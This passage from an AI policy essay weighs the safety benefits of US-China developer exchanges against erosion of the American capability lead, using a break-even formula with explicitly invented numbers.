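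A two-day meeting about published safety tests probably transfers very little compared with distillation from tens of millions of exchanges with a leading model. Distillation is therefore a good reason to worry less about dialogue. It isn't a good reason to worry less about joint engineering, because a model's answers show what it can do, while an engineer can explain how the developer trained it and which attempts failed.

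Defences against distillation may also make safety work harder. The agencies advise American companies to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect copying. Outside safety testers also send many unusual requests, so they could receive altered answers without knowing it. Rivals that test each other by agreement could promise not to keep each other's data, like the promise OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026. This would reduce the risk of copying without distorting the test results.

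### A break-even example with invented numbers

Estimates of the American lead range from four months to as much as nine. The lower figure comes from a Mozilla report on open-weight models, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and the higher one from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An exchange that shortened the lead by two weeks would remove about 5 to 12 percent of it.

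Whether that is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *w*, the weeks of lead lost because of the contact;
- *v*, the harm from losing one week, measured as an increase in the chance of a catastrophe;
- *p*, the chance that the rival adopts a safety measure because of the contact;
- *s*, how much the measure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

The exchange is worthwhile if *p* × *s* is greater than *w* × *v*, so the break-even value of a week is *p* × *s* divided by *w*. Anyone who thinks losing a week does more harm than this should refuse the exchange. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

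| What the developers share | Weeks lost (*w*) | Chance of adoption with contact | Chance without | Difference (*p*) | Fall in risk (*s*) | Break-even value of a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpublished training method | 6 | 90% | 85% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| A test for dangerous skills | 2 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Suppose an official thinks that each lost week adds 0.02 points to the chance of a catastrophe. Sharing the test adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 points of risk and removes 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it is just worthwhile. It breaks even when *p* is 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 8 percent. If the rival's chance of adopting the test without help were 25 percent instead of 20, *p* would be only 5 percent and the official should refuse. At the original figures, the official should share incident reports but not the training method.

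The answer depends most on the value of a week of lead. All three exchanges are worthwhile if a week is worth 0.002 points, and none is if it is worth 0.2 points. Doubling the weeks lost only halves the break-even value. People could easily disagree a hundredfold about the value of a week because they disagree about what a lead is for.

tilmanr and Schaeffer value the American lead because it could let companies slow down and spend more time on safety. They would therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies did slow down. Since part of China's capability comes from American models, its developers might slow down somewhat too. Someone who expects American companies to race ahead whatever their lead would see little safety value in an extra week. Someone who mainly fears Chinese military power would value it highly.

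When an exchange reveals almost no capability, the value of a week's lead hardly matters, and the answer depends on *p* and *s*. Sharing incident reporting practices could reveal almost no capability and still achieve nothing if the rival would have adopted them anyway. If a safety measure encouraged the rival to take many more risks, as RAND fears, *s* could even be negative, and the exchange would do harm even if the lead didn't shrink.
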